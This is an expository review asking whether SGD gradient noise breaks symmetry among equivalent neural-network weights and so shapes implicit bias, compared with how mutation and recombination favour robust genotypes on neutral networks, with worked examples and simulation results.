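# Does gradient noise explain the implicit bias of neural network training by breaking symmetry among equivalent weights? A comparison with mutation and recombination

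## Equivalent weights, gradient noise and implicit bias

A neural network is a function that turns inputs, such as the pixels of an image, into outputs, such as a label. Its outputs depend on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, and training changes the weights until the outputs match a set of examples. In large networks, many settings of the weights match the examples equally well, but a training procedure tends to end at some of these settings rather than others. This tendency is called the procedure's implicit bias. One proposed source is the noise in stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method. SGD is noisy because it uses only a few examples at each step, and this noise may push the weights toward some settings and away from other, equivalent ones.

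Evolutionary biology has a similar puzzle. Many genetic sequences produce the same organism or molecule, so natural selection does not favour any of them over the others, but mutation and recombination can make some more common. Whether noise in training likewise makes some equivalent weights more common than others, and whether this affects what a network learns, depends on what "equivalent" means.

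### A model with two weights

A simple network with one input x and two weights, u and w, computes f(x) = u·w·x. A parameter setting assigns a value to every weight. The settings (u, w) = (1, 1) and (2, 1/2) both give f(x) = x. Doubling u while halving w is therefore an exact symmetry, a change of weights that leaves the output unchanged on every input.

The loss measures the network's error. For an example with input x and target y, a common choice is ½(uwx − y)², and the training loss is the average over all examples. The gradient lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. For a single example, the slopes are wx(uwx − y) for u and ux(uwx − y) for w. Gradient descent repeatedly multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. Full-batch gradient descent uses the gradient on all the training data at each step. SGD uses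 the gradient on a random batch of examples, and the difference between the two gradients is the gradient noise.

Suppose the training data hold two examples, both with input 1, one with target 2 and one with target 0. Such randomness in the targets is called label noise. The loss is lowest when uw = 1. At (u, w) = (1, 1), the example with target 2 has gradient (−1, −1) and the other has (1, 1). These average to zero, so full-batch gradient descent stops, while SGD with one example per batch keeps moving. At (2, 1/2), the function and the loss are the same, but the gradients are (−1/2, −2) and (1/2, 2), so the noise in w is four times as large as the noise in u. Two settings that compute the same function can therefore differ in their gradient noise, which makes a systematic bias toward one of them possible.

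The strength of the noise depends on the training set-up. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, approximate SGD by a continuous-time process whose noise term scales with the learning rate divided by twice the batch size. The noise also depends on the data. If both targets had been 1, every example would have had zero gradient wherever uw = 1, and the noise would have vanished there.

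### Exact symmetries in common networks

Larger networks contain the same symmetry many times over, along with several others. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues them by architecture. A typical hidden neuron computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on through its outgoing weights. The most familiar of these functions is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns z when z is positive and zero otherwise. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), so every hidden ReLU neuron has a rescaling symmetry. Multiplying its incoming weights and constant by c, and its outgoing weights by 1/c, doesn't change the network's output.

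Hidden neurons also have no intrinsic order. Swapping two of them, together with all their weights, changes the parameters but not the function, so a layer of h neurons has h! equivalent orderings. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) counts 663,552 function-preserving permutations even in an attention layer with only two heads of width four.

When one linear layer follows another with no nonlinearity between them, the output depends only on the product of their weight matrices, W₂W₁. For any invertible matrix g, the weights gW₁ and W₂g⁻¹ therefore give the same output as W₁ and W₂, since (W₂g⁻¹)(gW₁) = W₂W₁. The same symmetry occurs in attention, the part of a transformer (the architecture of current language models) that weighs how relevant each word is to every other. Those weightings depend on a query matrix and a key matrix only through their product. Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025) point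 out in *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems* that this symmetry includes rescaling, permutation and sign flips as special cases.

The architecture can reduce this symmetry. Many language models encode word order with rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. A rotation inserted between the query and key matrices must then commute with the position-dependent rotation, and *GaugeQuant* (2026) shows that this leaves only independent rotations within two-dimensional planes. According to *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026), plain rescaling still leaves the model's function unchanged, and the corresponding symmetry between the value and output matrices also remains, since it does not depend on how the model encodes position.

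Normalization layers add a scale symmetry. Batch normalization subtracts from each neuron's input its mean over the batch and divides by its standard deviation. Multiplying all the incoming weights by a positive factor c multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by c, so the output does not change. Unlike in the ReLU case, no other weights in the network have to change to compensate.

Rescalings and invertible matrices form continuous families, so each gives a degenerate direction in weight space, along which the loss does not change and the weights can drift in small random steps. Permutations instead give separate copies. Swapping two neurons relabels the weights without changing their sizes, so the gradient noise is relabeled in the same way. If the random starting weights treat all neurons alike, SGD is equally likely to reach either ordering, and the one it reaches is a matter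 of chance, or spontaneous symmetry breaking. Rescaling, however, changes the sizes of the weights and therefore the noise.

This list of symmetries is incomplete for some networks. For networks that use the smooth function tanh instead of ReLU, Zhao and colleagues report proofs that, under certain conditions, permutations and sign flips account for all the weight settings that compute the same function. But ReLU networks can have hidden symmetries. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(ax + b) outputs zero for every x at both (a, b) = (0, 0) and (0, −1), though no rescaling or permutation turns one setting into the other.

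### Genotypes, phenotypes and synonymous codons

In biology, a genotype is a genetic sequence, and a phenotype is the observable structure, trait or behaviour it produces. The genotype–phenotype map assigns a phenotype to each genotype. Fitness measures reproductive success, and selection makes fitter types more common. Mutation alters a sequence at random. Recombination builds a new sequence from parts of two parental ones, as when paired chromosomes exchange DNA while egg and sperm cells form.

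The map is usually many-to-one, and the genetic code is the standard example. A codon is a run of three letters of DNA or RNA. The US National Human Genome Research Institute's *Talking Glossary of Genomic and Genetic Terms* (2022) lists 64 codons, of which 61 specify amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and 3 are stop signals. The 61 codons specify only 20 amino acids, so most amino acids have several codons. GAA and GAG both specify glutamic acid, so a mutation from one to the other is synonymous, meaning that it leaves the protein's sequence unchanged. The redundancy is larger still for folded RNA molecules. According to *Maximum mutational robustness in genotype–phenotype maps follows a self-similar blancmange-like curve*, there are 4ᴸ sequences of length L but only about 1.8ᴸ folded shapes.

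Stephens, in *"Effective" Fitness Landscapes for Evolutionary Systems*, calls the equal fitness of such genotypes a "symmetry" and notes that selection preserves it by definition. Mutation, however, may not preserve it. Leucine, for example, has six codons. Of the nine possible single-letter changes to CUG, four give another leucine codon. Only two of the nine changes to UUA do, and two more produce a stop signal. A genotype's mutational robustness is the share of its single mutants that keep its phenotype or fitness, which here is 4/9 for CUG and 2/9 for UUA. Mutation can therefore affect two codons with the same meaning differently, as SGD does with (1, 1) and (2, 1/2). This allows induced symmetry breaking, in which an operator other than selection systematically favours some of the equivalent options.

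"Neutral network" is a genetics term unrelated to neural networks. In *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen use it for a set of equally fit genotypes linked by single mutations. Serine has six codons, but they form two neutral networks because no single-letter change leads from the four that begin with UC to the two that begin with AG.

Synonymous codons are also less equivalent than textbooks suggest. A 2022 study of yeast reported fitness effects for most synonymous mutations in 21 genes. Critics challenged its methods, and the researchers later conceded that they had overestimated the size of the effects, but defended their main conclusion. By contrast, Rao, Sokirniy and colleagues (2026), in *Synonymous mutations in essential genes infrequently produce fitness effects*, tested 8,558 potential synonymous mutations in 128 essential genes in human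 cells and found effects on growth about 38 times less often than for mutations that change an amino acid. They measured growth in cell culture, not the fitness of a whole organism, and Li, Majic and Westmann (2026), in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, regard the question as unsettled. The equal fitness of synonymous codons is an empirical finding and often only approximate, whereas the symmetries of a network follow from algebra and are exact apart from a computer's rounding errors.

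In the comparison between training and evolution, a parameter setting corresponds to a genotype, the function it computes to a phenotype, and low training loss to high fitness. The full-batch gradient corresponds to selection, and gradient noise corresponds to mutation and recombination.

### The same function or the same fit

Two parameter settings can have equal loss because they compute the same function, or because they compute different functions that fit the training data equally well. Suppose the small model has a second input with its own pair of weights, so that f(x₁, x₂) = u₁w₁x₁ + u₂w₂x₂, and the only training example has inputs (1, 1) and target 1. The zero-loss set then consists of all settings with u₁w₁ + u₂w₂ = 1. Some of these settings compute f = x₁, and others compute the average of x₁ and x₂. On the new input (1, 0), the first function returns 1 and the second returns 1/2.

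With four weights and one condition, the set of allowed weights is three-dimensional. Two of the dimensions correspond to rescaling the weights within each pair, which never changes the function. Moving along the third changes the function by shifting reliance from one input to the other.

Weights related by an exact symmetry compute the same function by definition, so a choice among them cannot by itself change what the network has learned. A choice within the zero-loss set can change the function, because the training data do not fully determine it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that once the training error is zero, the training objective no longer distinguishes among the solutions. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) used gradient descent from random starting points to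 train networks of two ReLU neurons to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The runs ended at six distinct networks in two families, which solve the same task with different functions.

The qualifier "by itself" matters because training may continue after the choice. In the earlier one-input model with targets 2 and 0, a single SGD step on the example with target 2, at a learning rate of 0.1, moves the weights from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1) and raises the product uw from 1 to 1.21. Starting from (2, 1/2), the same update rule moves the weights to (2.05, 0.7) and raises uw from 1 to 1.435. The two settings gave the same output on every input before the step, but they no longer do. An exact symmetry can therefore influence the learned function indirectly, through later training.

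The literature does not always distinguish the two kinds of equivalence, because "symmetry" often refers to the loss alone. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, state that every change of weights that preserves the function also preserves the loss, but that a change can preserve the loss without preserving the function. Zhao and colleagues give an example from self-supervised learning, in which a network trains on data without labels. If the loss depends only on inner products between pairs of outputs, rotating all the outputs together changes the function but not the loss.

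There may also be no weight settings that reach zero loss. Ziyin and colleagues argue that perfect fits are irrelevant for large language models because the available training text far exceeds the size of the models. For such models, the comparison has to be among weight settings with equally low loss.

### Three readings of the question

*Understanding and inverse design of implicit bias in stochastic learning* (2026) lists research on gradient noise that covers escape from sharp minima (weights around which the loss curves steeply), label noise and the statistical structure of the noise, with parameter symmetries as a further perspective. The claim that noise explains implicit bias by breaking symmetry can therefore mean three things.

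The claim that gradient noise explains implicit bias can mean that noise determines which parameter setting training reaches among those that compute the same function. Ziyin and colleagues prove a theorem of this type: along each degenerate direction in a broad class, noise moves the weights toward a noise equilibrium, where it no longer pushes them systematically. The choice of setting doesn't change the outputs, but it matters to anyone who tries to infer a network's computation from its activity. Theiss and colleagues measured how similar each network's hidden activity is for different inputs, and found that networks with exactly the same function can have nearly uncorrelated patterns of similarity.

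A stronger claim is that noise selects a function among those that fit the data. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) collects results of this kind, including a bias toward sparser solutions in diagonal linear networks. The two-input model above is the smallest such network, and its sparse solutions are f = x₁ and f = x₂, not mixtures of the two. SGD should be compared with full-batch gradient descent, which has its own implicit bias. For example, if the plain linear model ax₁ + bx₂ is trained without noise on the same single example, with both weights starting at zero, a and b receive identical gradients and both end at 1/2. So if SGD reliably ends at a certain kind of function, that alone is not evidence that noise is the cause.

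The strongest claim is that noise selects functions that generalize, meaning those that also do well on new data. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) describes the implicit effect of SGD and related algorithms as one of the most widely discussed explanations of generalization, and mentions that noise may help them leave sharp minima. In *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026) start by observing that, among the infinitely many solutions that fit the training data, SGD consistently finds ones that generalize well. This observation is about SGD as a whole, so it doesn't isolate the effect of noise.

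Noise can improve generalization only by changing the function the network computes, since two weight settings with the same function make the same errors on new data. But changing the function does not always improve generalization. For example, if noise leads to sparse solutions in the two-input model, it may help the network find the true rule when that rule is f = x₁, but it leads the network away from the true rule when that rule is the average of the two inputs.

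## Theory of how mutation and recombination separate equally fit genotypes

In the simplest models of evolution, a genotype's share of the next generation is its current share times its fitness, divided by the population's mean fitness. The shares of two equally fit genotypes therefore grow or shrink by the same factor. If one starts twice as common as the other, it stays twice as common while selection acts alone. Stephens, in *Effect of Mutation and Recombination on the Genotype-Phenotype Map*, defines the symmetry between equally fit genotypes by this constant ratio. The ratio can change by chance, or because mutation and recombination affect the two genotypes differently.

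### Chance and systematic preference

Real populations are finite, so each generation is a random sample of the possible offspring. A population with 50 copies of each of two equally fit genotypes may have 53 and 47 in the next generation, and selection does not restore the balance. These fluctuations add up until one genotype disappears, which is a case of spontaneous symmetry breaking. Chance determines which one disappears, and over many runs each genotype survives about half the time.

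Mutation can instead produce the same preference in every run. For example, suppose a site has two equally fit variants, 0 and 1, and each generation 1 mutates to 0 with probability 0.15 and 0 mutates to 1 with probability 0.10. A large population settles with 60% of its members carrying 0, because mutations in the two directions then balance (0.6 × 0.10 = 0.4 × 0.15). It reaches this mixture from any starting point, so the symmetry breaking is induced.

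Stephens uses the term "induced" even when the two mutation rates are equal. Mutation then favours whichever variant is rarer, but only until the ratio reaches 50:50. A lasting preference for one variant requires unequal rates or some other asymmetry, and only a lasting preference could explain why a process keeps ending in the same place.

Recombination can also let chance decide which of two equally fit genotypes takes over a population. In an example from Stephens, genotypes have two sites, 00 and 11 both have fitness 1, and 01 and 10 have fitness 0. A population can in principle stay balanced between 00 and 11, but the update equations imply that this balance is unstable, although Stephens describes it as stable. If 60% of the survivors of selection are 00 and 40% are 11, and every offspring takes one site from each of two random parents, then 36% of the offspring are 00 and 16% are 11.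 The rest are 01 or 10 and do not survive, so 00 rises to 69% of the next survivors. The rarer genotype loses a larger share of its offspring because it mates more often with the other genotype. A small random excess of either genotype therefore grows until that genotype takes over, and different runs can end with different genotypes.

### Effective fitness

Stephens measures the influence of mutation and recombination in units of fitness. The effective fitness of a genotype is the fitness that would produce the actual change in its share if selection acted alone. It equals the mean fitness of the population times the genotype's share in the next generation, divided by its current share. In the one-site example, if both variants have fitness 2 and start at 50%, mutation raises the share of 0 to 52.5% after one generation. The effective fitness of 0 is then 2 × 52.5/50 = 2.1, and that of 1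 is 1.9.

A two-site example shows how a preference can arise even when all sites mutate at the same rate. The genotypes 00 and 01 both have fitness 1, while 11 has fitness 10 and 10 has fitness 0.1. All four start with a quarter of the population, and each site mutates with probability μ. Offspring of type 01 can come from 01 parents without any mutation, from 00 or 11 parents with one mutation, or from 10 parents with two. Weighting each route by the parent's fitness gives the effective fitness of 01:

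(1 − μ)² × 1 + μ(1 − μ) × (1 + 10) + μ² × 0.1 = 1 + 9μ − 9.9μ²

The same calculation for 00 gives:

(1 − μ)² × 1 + μ(1 − μ) × (1 + 0.1) + μ² × 10 = 1 − 0.9μ + 9.9μ²

At a mutation rate of 0.01, the effective fitness is about 1.089 for 01 and 0.992 for 00. The two genotypes are equally fit, but after one generation 01 is almost 10% more common than 00, because 11 leaves many offspring and is one mutation away from 01 but two away from 00.

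Stephens points out that such a flow can even go toward the less fit genotype. If 00 had fitness 1.05 instead of 1, its effective fitness at the same mutation rate would be about 1.04, still below the 1.09 of 01, so 01 would grow faster despite being less fit.

Recombination also separates 00 and 01. The calculation uses an equation from *Schemata Evolution and Building Blocks* (Stephens and Waelbroeck, 1997) for offspring that take the first part of their sequence from one parent and the rest from another. After selection, 11 makes up 83% of the parents, 00 and 01 about 8.3% each, and 10 less than 1%. Among recombined offspring, the share of 01 is the share of parents with 0 at the first site times the share with 1 at the second, which is (2/12.1) × (11/12.1), or about 15%. The share of 00 is (2/12.1) × (1.1/12.1), or about 1.5%. If recombination happens with probability r, the effective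 fitness is 1 + 9.9r/12.1 for 01 and 1 − 9.9r/12.1 for 00. These values are 1.08 and 0.92 at r = 0.1, and 1.82 and 0.18 at r = 1. 01 has the higher effective fitness because most mates are 11, and recombining 01 with 11 always produces 01 or 11, while recombining 00 with 11 always produces 01 or 10.

A genotype's effective fitness depends on the current make-up of the population. Once the shares stop changing, every genotype still present has an effective fitness equal to the population mean, but the shares need not be equal. With a mutation rate of 0.01 and no recombination, the two-site population settles with about 98% of its members at 11, 1.1% at 01 and 0.012% at 00. All four genotypes then have the same effective fitness, yet 01 is about 88 times as common as 00. Effective fitness measures the direction and speed of change, but explaining the change requires knowing which genotypes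 mutate or recombine into which others.

The preference for 01 in the two-site example depends on a much fitter neighbour, but a preference can also arise because one genotype loses fewer offspring to mutation. Stephens, García Olmedo and colleagues, in *Self-Adaptation in Evolving Systems*, study three genotypes that can all mutate into one another. A and C have fitness 2, and B has fitness 1. A mutates with probability 0.1, and the others with probability 0.01. When all three start with equal shares of the population, the effective fitness is about 1.82 for A and 2.09 for C. Repeating the update until the shares settle leaves C with about 93% of the population and A with 5%. In each generation, 99% of C's offspring are unchanged copies, compared with 90% of A's, and this gap compounds as a difference in fitness would.

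Such an effect is hard to identify in living organisms. Stephens notes that a genotype may appear to benefit from mutation or recombination when it really has an unobserved direct fitness advantage. This is one reason much of the work uses mathematical models, in which the fitness values are known.

### The spectral-radius theorem

van Nimwegen and colleagues study a case in which all viable genotypes have the same fitness and the same overall mutation rate. The genotypes form a neutral network, and they differ only in how many of their single mutants also lie on the network. Every genotype has K possible single mutants. An offspring mutates with probability μ, and then becomes one of these K mutants at random. Mutants outside the network have much lower fitness.

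Let P(s) be the share of genotype s among the members of the network, once the population has settled, and let c be the fitness of these members divided by the mean fitness of the population. Then

P(s) = c × [(1 − μ) P(s) + (μ/K) × (sum of P(t) over the neutral neighbours t of s)]

The first term counts offspring that do not mutate, and the second counts mutants that arrive from neighbouring genotypes. The equation leaves out arrivals from outside the network, because unfit genotypes have few offspring and few of these mutate back. Adding up the equation over all genotypes gives 1 = c × [1 − μ + (μ/K) D], where D is the average number of neutral neighbours per member of the population. Using this to eliminate c, the terms with 1 − μ cancel, and so does the factor μ/K. What remains is

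D × P(s) = sum of P(t) over the neutral neighbours t of s

The adjacency matrix of the network has a row and a column for each genotype, with a 1 where two genotypes are neighbours and a 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the list of shares by this matrix gives the same list scaled by D, so the shares are an eigenvector of the matrix and D is its eigenvalue. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, the matrix of a connected network has only one eigenvector, up to scale, whose entries are all positive. This principal eigenvector has the largest eigenvalue, called the spectral radius. The shares in a large population therefore settle on the principal eigenvector, and the population's average number of neutral neighbours is the spectral radius.

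Neither the mutation rate nor the fitness values appear in the final equation. A lower mutation rate only slows the approach to the final distribution. The layout of the network alone determines which of the equally fit genotypes become common. Van Nimwegen and colleagues test this prediction on simulated RNA molecules.

The smallest interesting case has two sites, with genotypes 00, 01 and 10 equally fit and 11 lethal. The neutral network is then the chain 01–00–10. Both single mutants of 00 are viable, but 01 and 10 each have one viable and one lethal single mutant. If x is the share of 00 and y the share of each end of the chain, the equation gives D × x = 2y and D × y = x, so D = √2 and x = √2 × y. Since x + 2y = 1, genotype 00 makes up 41.4% of the population and each end makes up 29.3%, whereas in an even spread each would make up a third. The population's mean robustness is √2/2, or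 about 0.71, compared with 0.67 for an even spread.

The flows between the genotypes explain the difference. If each genotype starts with a third of the population, each loses μ/3 of the population to mutation. Genotype 00 regains the same amount from the two ends. Each end regains only μ/6, all of it from 00, because its other mutational neighbor is the lethal genotype. The ends therefore shrink, and the share of 00 rises until the flows balance.

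A genotype's share depends both on how many neutral neighbours it has and on how common those neighbours are, and so on the whole network. Altenberg (2015), in *Fundamental Properties of the Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, illustrates this with genotypes that have 1 to 64 copies of a gene. Mutation adds or removes one copy, and the genotype at one end is lethal. Of the 63 viable genotypes, 62 have only viable neighbours, yet the shares of these 62 differ by a factor of up to 20. Shares rise with distance from the lethal end because a lineage far from it needs many mutations before it can produce a lethal offspring.

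Altenberg compares this chain with the network of all 64 three-letter genetic sequences, again with one lethal genotype. The genetic load, the fraction of fitness that a population loses to mutation, is 44 times as large in the three-letter network. Both networks have the same number of viable genotypes, so the difference comes entirely from how mutation connects them.

### Small populations as single random walkers

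The theorem assumes a very large population. The result is different when the population size N times the mutation probability μ is far below 1. In a population of 1,000 with a mutation probability of one in ten million, a new mutant appears about once every 10,000 generations. By then, the previous mutant's descendants have typically either died out or taken over the whole population, so at most times all members have the same genotype.

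A harmful mutant quickly disappears. A neutral mutant is one of N equally fit individuals, so its descendants take over with probability 1/N. When they do, the whole population has moved to a neighbouring genotype, like a single random walker taking a step. The population steps from one genotype to a given neutral neighbour at rate N × (μ/K) × (1/N) = μ/K. This rate is the same for every pair of neighbours and in both directions, so over a long time the walker visits all genotypes on the network equally often. On the chain 01–00–10, it spends a third of its time at each genotype. Its average robustness is 0.67, which equals the plain average over the network, so the population gains no robustness.

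With a single walker, lethal mutations are as likely per offspring as in a large population, but genotypes do not compete. In a large population, lineages at 01 lose offspring to the lethal genotype 11, while lineages at 00 lose none and fill the vacant places. A single walker at 01 that produces a lethal mutant stays at 01. This limit matters for the comparison with SGD because standard SGD also moves one parameter setting at a time.

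Small populations lose the preference for robust genotypes, but they keep preferences that come from unequal mutation rates. In the example with one site and two variants, if both mutation rates were a million times lower but kept their ratio of 3 to 2, the walker would still leave variant 1 at 1.5 times the rate it leaves variant 0, and so would still spend 60% of its time at variant 0.

The strength of the preference for genotypes with many neutral neighbours also depends on how harmful mutants are treated. van Nimwegen and colleagues compare two random walks, the blind ant and the myopic ant. The blind ant picks any of the K possible mutants and stays put if its choice lies outside the network, as a small population does. The myopic ant picks only among neutral neighbours, so it moves at every step and spends time at each genotype in proportion to its number of neutral neighbours. On the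 three-genotype chain, the blind ant spends 33% of its time at 00 and the myopic ant 50%, while a large population has 41% of its members there.

A population's starting point can also make its later gain in robustness look larger. A population that first finds the network by mutation from outside tends to arrive at a genotype with many neighbours outside the network, and so with low robustness. On the chain, it can only arrive at 01 or 10, each with a robustness of 0.5. The average robustness of a large population would then rise to 0.71, but a population spread evenly over the chain already has an average of 0.67. The average over the network is therefore the better baseline for judging whether evolution favours robust genotypes.

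### Why recombination strengthens the preference

*Recombination and mutational robustness in neutral fitness landscapes* (Klug, Park and Krug, 2019) adds recombination to the same three-genotype chain, again for a very large population. When the fragile genotypes 01 and 10 recombine, the offspring is either 00, which is robust and survives, or 11, which dies, removing two copies of variant 1 from the population.

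Let q be the fraction of the population with variant 1 at a given site when every offspring recombines. If the two sites are independent, about q² of the offspring have variant 1 at both sites and die. Selection therefore lowers the frequency of variant 1 at each site by about q² per generation, and mutation raises it by about μ, the mutation probability per site, so the two balance when q is about √μ. This agrees with the exact solution of Klug and colleagues, in which mean robustness is about 1 − √μ. When μ is 1 in 10,000, genotype 00 makes up 98% of the population, compared with 41% without recombination, and mean robustness is 0.99 rather than 0.71.

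Recombination can raise mean robustness even when it is rare, as long as its probability r is well above μ. Mean robustness is then about 1 − √(μ/r), which is 0.9 when μ is 1 in 10,000 and r is 1 in 100. If recombination is much rarer than mutation, robustness stays close to 0.71.

To predict which genotypes benefit, Klug and colleagues introduce the recombination weight. A genotype's weight is the probability that an offspring has that genotype, summed over all ordered pairs of viable parents and divided by the number of all possible genotypes. The two-site model has nine such pairs. If every offspring takes one site from each parent, the probabilities sum to 4 for 00, 2 each for 01 and 10, and 1 for 11. Dividing by the four possible genotypes gives weights of 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4. Without recombination, all three viable genotypes have the same weight, 3/4. The weight depends only on which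 genotypes are viable and how recombination works, so it can be computed without simulating a population.

The effect is also large in longer sequences. Klug and colleagues analyse a "mesa" landscape, in which a genotype is viable if it differs from a reference sequence by at most k mutations. With 1,000 sites and k = 100, most viable genotypes have close to 100 mutations, because there are more ways to place 100 mutations than 50. A population spread evenly over the viable genotypes would therefore be mostly at the edge of the mesa, with a mean robustness of about 0.2. Mutation and selection alone raise this to 0.572, but most of the population remains at the edge. With strong recombination, the population moves into the interior, where nearly all single mutants are viable, and mean robustness rises to about 1.000.

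The results above concern regular landscapes, in which the central genotypes are also the most robust to mutation. Szöllősi and Derényi (2008), in *The Effect of Recombination on the Neutral Evolution of Genetic Robustness*, generated 100,000 random neutral networks of each of two kinds, with 200 genotypes per network. With mutation alone, the average number of neutral neighbours in a large population was about 1.7 or 1.8 times the network average, depending on the kind of network. When recombination was 100 times as frequent as mutation, the ratio rose to 3.0 in one kind and to 4.0 in the other, where the best-connected genotypes also tend to be the most central. They also found that robustness evolves in finite populations only if the population size times the mutation rate exceeds 1, with or without recombination.

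Recombination does not always lead to the most robust genotype. Klug and colleagues also consider landscapes in which each genotype is viable or lethal at random. In these landscapes, recombination raises robustness on average, but it occasionally lowers robustness by trapping a population in a small, isolated group of viable genotypes. They construct an "atoll", a ring of viable genotypes around a lethal centre, in which a high recombination weight is not associated with high robustness. Recombination favours genotypes that many viable pairs of parents can produce, which leads to robustness only where those genotypes also have many viable mutants.

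Recombination can favor a robust genotype over a fitter one. Klug and colleagues simulated evolution on a fitness landscape that covers all 256 combinations of eight mutations and is based on measurements of the fungus *Aspergillus niger*. With little recombination, the population settled on the fittest genotype, which has seven viable single mutants out of eight, but with frequent recombination it settled on a less fit genotype whose eight single mutants are all viable. As the recombination rate increased, mean robustness rose and mean fitness fell.

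### Conditions under which robustness evolves

van Nimwegen and colleagues state that a population is "typically" more robust than the average over its network. Altenberg proves that this always holds for large populations without recombination, under three conditions. Mutation between any two genotypes must be equally likely in both directions, genotypes outside the network must have zero fitness, and the genotypes on the network must not all have the same robustness.

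For the proof, let x(s) be any number assigned to genotype s, with at least one of these numbers nonzero. Consider the sum of x(s)x(t) over all ordered pairs of neighbours s and t, divided by the sum of x(s)² over all genotypes. Because the network's adjacency matrix is symmetric, the largest possible value of this ratio is the spectral radius. Setting every x(s) to 1 gives the average number of neutral neighbours, so the spectral radius cannot be smaller than this average. The two are equal only if every genotype has the same number of neutral neighbours, in which case there is no more robust genotype to favour.

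If mutation is not symmetric, the population can become less robust than the average over its network. Altenberg gives an example with three genotypes, in which mutation turns the first into the second, the second into the third and the third back into the first. The third is lethal, so all mutants of the first are viable and all mutants of the second are lethal. The population ends up at the second, because the first keeps turning into it and no viable genotype turns back into the first. In another example, mutation can go both ways but is biased toward a genotype with few viable neighbours. The probability that a mutant is viable is then 0.652 in the population and 0.667 on average over the network. A bias in mutation can therefore cancel or reverse the tendency toward robustness.

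No robustness evolves if mutants do not resemble their parents. Altenberg shows this for "house-of-cards" mutation, a common model in which a mutant's genotype does not depend on its parent's. Every genotype then has the same chance of producing a viable mutant, so no region of the network is safer than another. If random genotypes are almost never viable, the population loses nearly the full fraction μ of its fitness to mutation. Robustness therefore evolves only if mutation is local, so that the descendants of a robust genotype tend to be robust too.

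The exact independence from the mutation rate is also a special feature of the model, in which all viable genotypes have the same fitness and the rest have zero fitness. Altenberg proves that, with several nonzero fitness values and at most one mutation per reproduction, populations become relatively more robust as the mutation rate rises. Relative robustness here means how much fitness the population keeps, on a scale from the worst possible loss at that mutation rate to no loss.

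### Robustness and the discovery of new genotypes

Altenberg also cautions that the number of possible genotypes usually far exceeds the size of any population, so no real population can spread over a whole network as the theorem describes. Klug and Krug (2022), in *Conflicting effects of recombination on the evolvability and robustness in neutrally evolving populations*, simulate finite populations. They measure both robustness and evolvability, the latter for example by how quickly a population discovers new viable genotypes.

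In one set of simulations, a population of 100 individuals evolves with sequences of ten sites, and half of all genotypes are lethal. When mutations are very rare, the population behaves like a single random walker. Its mean robustness is 0.5, the network average, and recombination makes almost no difference. At higher mutation rates, several genotypes coexist, robustness rises above the average, and recombination increases it much further.

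The same concentration around robust genotypes slows exploration. With frequent recombination, the population takes extremely long to discover every viable genotype. Some regions of the network are connected only by narrow paths with many lethal genotypes on either side. An individual on such a path often produces lethal offspring when it recombines with the majority, so the population rarely gets across. If all genotypes are viable, recombination does not slow exploration in this way.

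A second model has an unlimited number of sites, so every mutation is new. When half of the genotypes are lethal and offspring have an average of 0.1 mutations, two random members of the population differ at about ten sites without recombination, but at only about one if every offspring recombines. Genotypes in the population start to become more similar once recombination events are more common than mutations. A moderate amount of recombination speeds up the discovery of new genotypes because it combines existing mutations in new ways. A large amount slows discovery again, but in this model discovery is never slower than it is without recombination.

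Some of these effects depend on how a simulation implements recombination. In one common scheme, the simulation first selects the survivors, then randomly draws the parents of recombining offspring from them. This second random draw adds to the chance fluctuations in the population. Klug and Krug find that it reduces genetic diversity even when every genotype is viable, so the reduction does not require a preference for robust genotypes. They avoid this problem in their main simulations by combining selection and recombination in a single step.

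## Simulations and laboratory tests in evolving populations

Stephens raised the problem that a genotype in a real organism may have a hidden direct advantage. Simulations avoid this problem, and laboratory experiments can reduce it by keeping the selection criterion constant and changing only the population size or the mutation rate.

### Simulated RNA molecules

Van Nimwegen and colleagues tested the spectral-radius theorem on a neutral network small enough to list completely. They chose a folded shape for RNA molecules of 18 letters and used standard software to predict how each sequence folds. One connected network of sequences with this shape has 51,028 members. Each sequence has 54 single mutants, of which 12.0 on average are also on the network, with a range from 1 to 24. The network's spectral radius is 15.7, so members of a large population should have an average of 15.7 neutral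 neighbours.

The simulated molecules replicated in a flow reactor, a vessel whose outflow keeps the population roughly constant. Those with the target shape replicated about once per time unit, and all others about once per 10,000 time units. Fitness depended only on the predicted shape, so folding more stably did not directly increase a sequence's fitness.

Populations of 10,000 converged on an average of 15.7 neutral neighbours, whether they started from a sequence with 5 or one with 24. The decline in populations that started at 24 shows that evolution did not simply maximize robustness. The result also rules out the "myopic ant" model, in which a single walker always moves to a neutral neighbour, because that walker would average only about 13.0 on this network.

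The researchers then varied the population size from 20 to 10,000 and used three mutation rates. The average number of neutral neighbours depended only on the product of population size and mutation rate. When the product was below 1, the average was close to 12.0, as for a single random walker. It rose with the product and levelled off at 15.7 when the product reached about 500. Reaching 500 requires a population of 1,000 if half of all offspring mutate, but 50,000 if one in a hundred mutates. The rise from 12.0 to 15.7 is a 31% increase in robustness over an even spread.

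### Mutation rates without a direct effect on fitness

Stephens and colleagues let the mutation rate evolve in a population of 500 strings. Six bits of each string represented an integer from 0 to 63, and fitness depended only on that integer. Another 3 to 16 bits set the string's own rate of mutation, crossover (recombination at a random cutting point), or both. With 16 extra bits, every integer had 65,536 equally fit genotypes.

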